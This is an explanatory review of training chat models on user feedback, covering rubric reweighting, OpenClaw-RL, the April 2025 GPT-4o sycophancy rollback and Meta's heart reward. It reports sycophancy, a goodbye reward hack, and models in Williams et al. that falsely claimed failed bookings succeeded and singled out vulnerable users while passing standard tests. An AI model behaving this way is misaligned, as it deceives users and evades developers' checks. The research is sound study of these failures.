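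There were only about 20 features for each type of response, so the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. In a human evaluation, 97 per cent of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97 per cent of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings produced no disallowed content but answered only 85 per cent of harmless requests. (An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test, because the ratings contained too few examples of refusals marked as bad.)

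These weights stayed fixed during training. Since then, several methods have begun to change them as the policy learns. MetaRubric sorts rubric items into four levels of importance, from "nice to have" to things a response must never do, and gives each level a base weight ω. It then groups items that play a similar role and adjusts each group:

w = ω · exp(τ), with τ rising by η · (group's failure rate − average failure rate) after each stage.

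With η = 1, a group that fails 60 per cent of the time when the average is 40 per cent gets τ = 0.2, which raises a base weight of 4 to 4.9. The method limits how far τ can move so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one just because it is often missed. In one illustration, the penalty for overstating a study's findings goes from −6 to −8, while the reward for using the study's evidence falls from 6 to 5.

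With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 on a set of difficult medical conversations, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric and 13.3 for a competing training method that also kept the rubric fixed. Freezing both the wording and the weights of MetaRubric's rubric lowered its score by 3.2 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A higher weight in this system means that the policy keeps failing at something. It isn't evidence that the doctors who wrote the original items care more about it. *RuACT* (2026) tests a rule that is even less connected to anyone's preferences. The rule multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of current answers that pass the item. An item that half the answers pass gets one and a half times its original weight, only because it separates good answers from bad ones. Once every answer passes, the weight returns to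 its original value.

Weights adjusted for training one model may not be much use for training another. Fan and Yoon trained a new model on MetaRubric's final rubric from the start. The new model recovered only 5 per cent of MetaRubric's gain on the medical conversations and 21 per cent on a dental imaging test. On both, it scored lower than a model trained in the ordinary way on the original rubric.

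## Chat assistants trained on what users write back

Unlike Ye and Benton's method, which has to request every expert comment, a chat assistant gets comments without asking, because users who dislike an answer often say so in their next message. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that learns from these messages while people use OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The system turns each message into a score and, where possible, a hint. It updates the model after every 16 training examples, without human approval.

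### A score and a hint from one message

Suppose a user asks for the short version of a car park's rules. The assistant writes "Certainly! Here is a full overview", followed by four paragraphs that correctly give the price as £2 an hour. The user replies, "no, I asked for the short version".

A grader, called the judge, reads the answer and the reply and votes 1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral. The system collects several votes and takes the majority as the reward, r. Here r is −1. Training applies it to every token of the answer, a token being a word or part of one:

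score loss = max(−r·ρ, −r·clip(ρ)).

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the assistant wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28, which limits how far one batch can move the model. Training reduces the loss, so a reward of −1 makes every token of the answer less likely.

For the second path, the judge decides whether the reply contains anything that could have improved the answer. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't. If the reply does, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Answer in one or two sentences." The system adds the hint to the original conversation and calculates how likely the same model would then have been to write each token. At each position it looks at the four tokens that the model found likeliest without the hint. For each of these tokens, v,

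A(v) = share(v) · clip(log p(v with hint) − log p(v without hint), −1, 1),

where share(v) is the token's share of the four tokens' combined probability. The loss has the same form as before, added up over the four tokens:

hint loss = Σ max(−A(v)·ρ(v), −A(v)·clip(ρ(v))).

Suppose only two opening words are likely. The hint lowers the probability of "Certainly" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of "Parking" from 0.2 to 0.5. The price has a probability of 0.9 with or without the hint.

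| Token | Signal from the score | Signal from the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" (written) | −1 | −0.52 |
| "Parking" (not written) | none | +0.23 |
| "£2" (written) | −1 | 0 |

The score omits the reason for the complaint. It would also have been −1 if the user had written that the price was wrong, and it penalises the correct price as much as the padding. The hint path does not penalise the price, and it favours a word that the assistant didn't write.

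Wang and colleagues add the two losses:

total loss = w₁ · score loss + w₂ · hint loss, with both weights set to 1.

The total still pushes down "£2", but this should average out over many conversations because correct prices also appear in answers that earn a 1. The score has the advantage of being available for most replies, while a hint is available only when a user explains what was wrong.

A badly chosen hint can pull the model towards text it would almost never write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore generates three hints and uses the one that changes the model's list of most likely tokens the least. This probably favours mild hints over drastic ones. In a test with a larger model, the combined method took 12.5 sessions to learn a user's preferences with hints chosen this way and 16.1 with hints chosen at random. Training with the score alone took 15.8 sessions, so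 adding random hints didn't help.

### Three simulated users

All the tests of the personal assistant used simulated users, played by the language model Qwen3-32B, who worked on school maths problems. A student disliked bold text, numbered lists and other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". None mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The table shows how many sessions passed before the model's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row, averaged over five runs and the three users.

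| Method | One model shared by all three | Separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which does the same | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly beat using either alone. Hints alone were slowest, although each hint contains more information than a score. But with separate training, the combined method was no faster than storing memories, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. A stored memory is also easier to inspect and delete than a change to the model's weights.

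Sharing a model made training faster. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the three goals are linked. Another possible reason is that three users produce 16 training examples sooner than one user does.

The simulated users had simple, fixed wishes and were never mistaken about them. The measure covers only satisfaction, so it would not detect a decline in accuracy. In one example, the untrained model's comment on a pupil's work was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, the model wrote several paragraphs of praise with emojis and congratulated the pupil on not dividing by four. In the paper's other experiments, on tasks such as operating a computer, models learned from program outputs and test results, so those experiments provide little evidence about learning from users' remarks.

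### Feedback in real conversation logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined what real users write back in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback, while negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and asking for missing information.

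Feedback was very common under this broad definition. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of 74 and 24 of 25, but those conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so the LMSYS figures probably overstate the rate. Praise was rare in both datasets.

Detecting feedback automatically was harder. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Its overall accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with the 67 per cent it would have scored by labelling every message as feedback. On short excerpts in which the last message was always feedback, it found 69 per cent of the messages with feedback. Newer models may well do better, but the judge for the simulated homework users had only 4 billion parameters.

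Liu and colleagues then used seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity, to score the prompts that came before the feedback. In LMSYS, randomly chosen prompts averaged 0.31 out of 1, prompts that led to complaints 0.23, and prompts that led to praise 0.18. Much of the praise was for complying with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. A system that rewarded praise would reinforce that compliance. In WildChat, the three averages were nearly equal, between 0.31 and 0.33.

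The quality of the first prompt matters because a complaint can contain information the assistant lacked when it answered. If the car park user had asked only for "the rules" and then complained about the length, the long answer might have been a reasonable guess. Training on that complaint teaches the model to guess that people want short answers, even when they ask for a full account.

### Where training on complaints helped

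To test whether the complaints were useful for training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts, with or without seeing the user's complaint. They trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 mostly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks. The table gives the results for WildChat data.

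| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked good or bad by the user's reaction | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
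| The same prompts, answered with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench both models did worse than when they were trained to imitate answers to random prompts. The WildBench pattern was the same with LMSYS data, and only Vicuna gained on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that WildBench requests are already clear and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

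In a reply to this study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the graders are at fault. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of revisions that dealt with the complaint from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Where only the revision with feedback dealt with the complaint, a stronger model asked to pick the better revision chose that one in just 34 per cent of the Gemini cases and 54 per cent of the Qwen cases.

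On real conversations, though, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user had asked, which is naturally easier for a model that has read the request. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is better for 2,000 answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors. Feedback raised the success rate on these answers from 86 to 96 per cent for Gemini and from 43 to 78 per cent for Qwen, and agreement with human annotators was high.

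Feedback on an answer helps a model repair that answer, but automatic graders can miss the repair. This only partly answers Liu and colleagues, who mainly asked whether training on complaints improves answers to new questions. Scores from the same GPT-4 grader rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, so a general bias against feedback can't easily explain both results.

### Training on the words without scoring them

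Two methods avoid turning the user's words into a number first. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, drop both the judge and the written hint. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier answer:

A(token) = log p(token, given the conversation and the next message) − log p(token, given the conversation).

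Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only one word. Training should then keep the "YES" and make the rest less likely.

The prompt's wording is crucial because a model that only predicted the conversation would make a long answer more likely when shown a complaint about length. By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the answer was long. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore tell the model to use the future message as a guide to its answer. They prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their replies, the method maximises the reward the user has in mind.

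The training data was about 14,000 real WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback. All five of Qwen3-8B's test scores rose. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts went from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval gain shrank to 1.4 points and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

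These results show that raw replies from real users can improve a model. Whether the text works better than a score is untested, because the researchers didn't train a score-based method on the same conversations. They compared their method with imitating the old answers in the logs, which made Qwen3-4B much worse. They used simulated users to test adaptation to individual users.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, provide a more direct comparison. Their model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. In the first of their two methods, training makes the second answer more likely as a response to the original question, when no critique is available:

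update = [R(second answer) − average R(first answers)] · ∇ log p(second answer, given the original question).

R is the ordinary score for the task, such as whether a puzzle's solution is correct, and ∇ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the second answer more likely. The score determines how strongly the model learns from the second answer, and the critique affects what that answer contains. The other method adds a loss for failing to predict the critique, −log p(critique, given the question and answer), so the model learns to anticipate objections. Both methods still use a score, but they don't calculate it from the critique.

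| Task | Score only | Learning from the second answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves), accuracy | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics (MATH500), accuracy | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Story writing (LitBench), score out of 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a note on only whether the first answer was correct. Learning from second answers then worked less well on the puzzles and the mathematics, which is good evidence that the critique's content matters. But a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques for a learner with 8 billion. Some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge, and few users explain a mistake as well as it does.

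### When a reply is not a verdict

*OpenClaw-RL* instructs its judge to count any request for a change as negative. This correctly penalizes an answer that draws the reply "no, I asked for the short version", but it also gives −1 to a full report when a user who is happy with it asks for a shorter version to put on a poster. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which learns individual preferences from follow-up messages, allows for replies that advance the task instead of correcting the last answer.

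The labelling rules in *WildReward* (2026) treat a plain follow-up question as neutral. If the message is unclear, the judge may mark the answer up or down based on its own assessment. This fills gaps in the data, but the resulting label reflects the judge's opinion rather than the user's. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs no such rule. In their examples, when a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the model barely changed. They chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it makes mistakes.

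Users can also be wrong. The judge's prompt in *OpenClaw-RL* includes the assistant's answer and the user's reply but not the original request. When a user writes "I asked for the short version", the judge can't check whether that's true. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because every vote relies on the same reply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading or malicious corrections could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering.

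For coding assistants, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has the judge quote the words that support its verdict, state its confidence and record whether the user's criticism is fair. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next message only to work out which steps of a task deserve credit, and keeps verified completion of the task as the main reward. A successful booking therefore still counts as a success if the user replies angrily. This protection requires a result that a program can check, so it doesn't extend to qualities such as the tone of an email.

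Many users give no feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew their data from roughly 20,000 conversations, about 6,000 of which ended after a single answer, even though the collection favours chats with feedback. A system that learns from the user's next message can learn nothing from these conversations, whether the user was happy or gave up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out that some users give up politely, which is hard to recognise from the text. It proposes learning from later actions instead, such as a purchase or a cancellation.

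*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) handles silence by modelling whether the user liked the answer separately from whether she would react at all. If she doesn't copy an answer, she may have disliked it or had no need to copy it. Feedback buttons have similar gaps. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to prefer long answers over useful questions. OpenAI had problems with rewards of this kind in GPT-4o in April 2025.

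Users' own corrections are easier to interpret. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud kept after editing its suggestions. Among real users of the working product, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. However, the method depends on users finishing the job themselves, and people who ask an assistant for a short summary rarely write one themselves.

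### One user's wish in everyone's model

Even a correctly understood complaint may apply only to the person who made it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, that is a good reason to change her recipe, but not to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9 per cent that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its classifications.

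The shared model in *OpenClaw-RL* avoided this problem because the three users had different jobs. The model could learn to be chatty in homework, detailed in grading and warm in comments to pupils without conflict. Suppose instead that 100 people ask about the same car park. Of these, 30 want a short answer and 70 want a long one, and half of those who dislike an answer write back. While the answers are long, the system receives 15 complaints and perhaps no praise, so it shortens its answers. It then receives 35 complaints that they are too short.

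A model that adapts quickly can make this worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, their model soon unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. This helps a user whose preferences change, but in a shared model it also lets one user's replies undo what the model learned from another's.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a separate record of each user's preferences and uses it to choose which stored memories the assistant retrieves. It updates the record with a crude score based on keywords in the user's next message and whether the topic has changed. The score will sometimes be wrong, but an error changes only that user's record, not the model's weights.

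## GPT-4o in April 2025: a reward from user reactions and the complaints that followed

The best-known failure of learning from users' reactions happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have objected. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which contain even less information than written replies because they give no reason. The written complaints came after the release and contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, but OpenAI didn't turn them into a reward.

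### What OpenAI says happened

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives far more detail. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

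OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. They weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

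This account is more cautious than the popular one, in which thumbs-up ratings turned ChatGPT into a flatterer. Neither post gives the weight of the new signal or reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without it, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. By contrast, OpenAI traced its later problem with goblins to one reward signal.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lowering the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have taken longer because it would have required retraining the model.

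### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

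The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, and this model had just been trained to earn thumbs. Suppose a sound update and a sycophantic one would each do well in such a test with probability 0.9. A good result then leaves the odds between them exactly where they were, however many users take part. If the testers would call a sycophantic model "off" with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.2, their vague remark triples the odds of sycophancy, as much as the first complaint about spilled soup did for harsh braking. (These probabilities are invented.)

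OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could comment before a release.

### What users reported, and what others infer

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that users complained the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had agreed with conspiracy theories and flat-earth beliefs. Others noticed worse performance on quantitative tasks. Some users were deliberately testing how far the model would go, so their examples are better evidence of what it could say than of how often it said it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user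 objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the model as saying "You are divine and chosen".

OpenAI itself reported equally serious problems, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Dai and colleagues infer that OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people posted about it. OpenAI says only that it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Dai and colleagues use the case to argue for public reporting schemes, since a subtler fault might never go viral.

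According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users believed that OpenAI had made its model agreeable on purpose, to keep them engaged and paying. Only about 0.05 per cent of the discussion blamed training on human feedback. OpenAI's posts describe a mistake in combining signals and contain no evidence of a plan to flatter users. A user can reliably report that the chatbot called her divine, but she can't see the reward that produced that response.

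*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, treats the rollback as a sign that sycophancy is not an edge case and that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. This fits OpenAI's account but goes beyond it, since one withdrawn update can't show how common sycophancy is.

### The weight at which flattery wins

The mechanism needs only two reward terms. Suppose a user plans to spend her savings on an ice-cream van in a town that already has nine, and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. An honest answer explains why the plan will probably fail. A flattering one calls it visionary. Let q be the score from the primary reward and a the predicted approval, and let

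total = q + λ·a,

where λ is the weight on approval. Say the honest answer has q = 8 and a = 4, and the flattering one has q = 5 and a = 9.

| Weight on approval, λ | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |

The order flips at λ = 0.6, which is the honest answer's lead on the primary reward (3) divided by the flattering answer's lead on approval (5). The honest answer keeps its three-point lead on the primary reward at every weight, but above 0.6 the flattering answer's weighted lead on approval is larger.

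In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose λ starts at 0.3. One engineer raises it to 0.5, and the honest answer still outscores the flattering one, 10.0 to 9.5. Another leaves λ at 0.3 but gives the model a memory, which allows more personal flattery and raises the flattering answer's approval score from 9 to 11. The honest answer still scores higher, 9.2 to 8.3. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 10.5 to 10.0. Anyone who tested the changes separately would have approved both. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, though its posts don't contain the figures needed to check.

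The approval weight at which flattery wins varies by question. If the honest answer leads by only one point on the primary reward, flattery wins at any weight above 0.2. Raising the weight will therefore worsen some kinds of answer long before others, probably starting with personal advice, where there is less evidence to base a primary reward on than in arithmetic.

In practice, training shifts probabilities and doesn't simply pick the winner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard idealisation:

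new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · exp(k · reward),

where k measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. At λ = 0.9 the flattering answer leads by 1.5 points. If the model originally gave it 10 per cent of the time and the honest answer otherwise, the share rises to 33 per cent with k = 1 and 69 per cent with k = 2.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when the average of exp(k · reward) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that don't, where k is larger for harder training. With gentle training, this means comparing average rewards. With hard training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score worse on average. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

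Their remedy is a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before this training. For the ice-cream van at λ = 0.9, the penalty is 1.5 points. Deciding when to penalize agreement is hard because users are often right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that suggest suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops revising its answers when given good reasons.

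### Hearts at Meta

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published the weights it gave its reward signals. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used its score in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million conversations in which they raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent. They counted a missing heart as a 0, whether the user disliked the answer or never gives hearts.

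The predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, which means that when one reply got a heart and another didn't, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

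They then trained three versions with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Users were randomly assigned one of the three, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
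| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many.

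Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 between two answers' scores means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56 per cent of the time, so the loss is real but not severe. It still conflicts somewhat with the claim in the paper's introduction that the rise of up to 28 per cent comes "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

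The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The more heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

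Each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, which may be part of the trouble. On the prompts used for the heart reward, answers weren't scored for helpfulness, so a pointless farewell wasn't penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. Then extra approval couldn't make up for unhelpfulness, as it can in a weighted sum.

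### When a learner can change its own evidence

A heart is supposed to be evidence about the reply, but a chatbot that says goodbye early also changes when people give hearts. The delivery robot example shows more simply why this matters. A complaint raised the probability that comfort matters much to the customer from 0.5 to 0.75, and silence lowered it to one third. The customer's overall chance of complaining is 0.4, so the average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, the same as the starting value. A learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly can expect to learn from feedback, but the average change it expects in its estimate is zero.

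Now suppose the robot can hide the complaint button. The customer is then always silent, and if the software still interprets silence the old way, the probability always falls to one third. The robot can then drive briskly because its own action produced the evidence that permits it. A noise model that accounted for the hidden button would give silence no weight and leave the probability at one half.

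*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns this into two definitions for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R, given the full history h of the agent's actions and observations.

- The process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities.
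- It is *uninfluenceable* if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over possible environments μ. The right reward then depends on facts about the world, and the agent's history only helps it find out which world it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the score for either career by a point, because 9 points as a banker is still more than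 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated this on a small grid, where the agent could fetch either money or a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight for the money. It expected 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. They propose using the answer the mother *would* have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. An agent with this rule fetched the stethoscope at once. The rule requires a reliable estimate of what she would have said, which is easy to get on a grid but hard to get with real people.

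A reader raised a good objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper. Suppose the reward is fixed from the start as the amount that the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that reward function, so the process passes both tests, but the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that make her smile.

A chatbot trained against a fixed predictor of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is closer to this second case than to the child. The reward function doesn't change, but the reward depends partly on the user's beliefs and mood, which the chatbot can influence. If the developer then retrains the predictor on ratings of the flattering answers, the chatbot's behaviour also affects its next reward function. The chatbot doesn't need a plan for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever earned approval, including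 effects on users that nobody intended.

### Models trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training.

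In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to give it.

Because not all users would reward such answers, Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This model looked no different from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and a developer who checks only averages would also miss the behaviour. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person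 who will rate its answer.

Much of the harmful behaviour remained even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training material, although scores on the standard tests improved. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

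These results depend on simulated users whose instructions made them reward bad answers. The experiments are good evidence of how training on such feedback affects a model, but they don't measure how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause harmful behaviour. Some people may also give misleading feedback deliberately to push a model towards such behaviour.

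The two cases with real users since then are milder. GPT-4o flattered people, and Meta's model became bubbly and said goodbye too often. Neither company reports that its model singled out vulnerable users, but neither describes a test that would have detected this. In Meta's trial, heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a person's state of mind matters most.

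Later research suggests that sycophancy can come from training for a harmless-sounding style as well as from rewarding what people like. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested for a preference for agreeable answers in three large collections of human preferences. The measure was the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But for mistaken claims about moral or personal matters,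 it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and was slightly negative in the collection designed to capture diverse values.

These data are comparisons rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so they don't establish what went wrong at OpenAI. They support its statement that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers, and they suggest that it matters a great deal who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

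Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, the greater personalisation that its first post promised users. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

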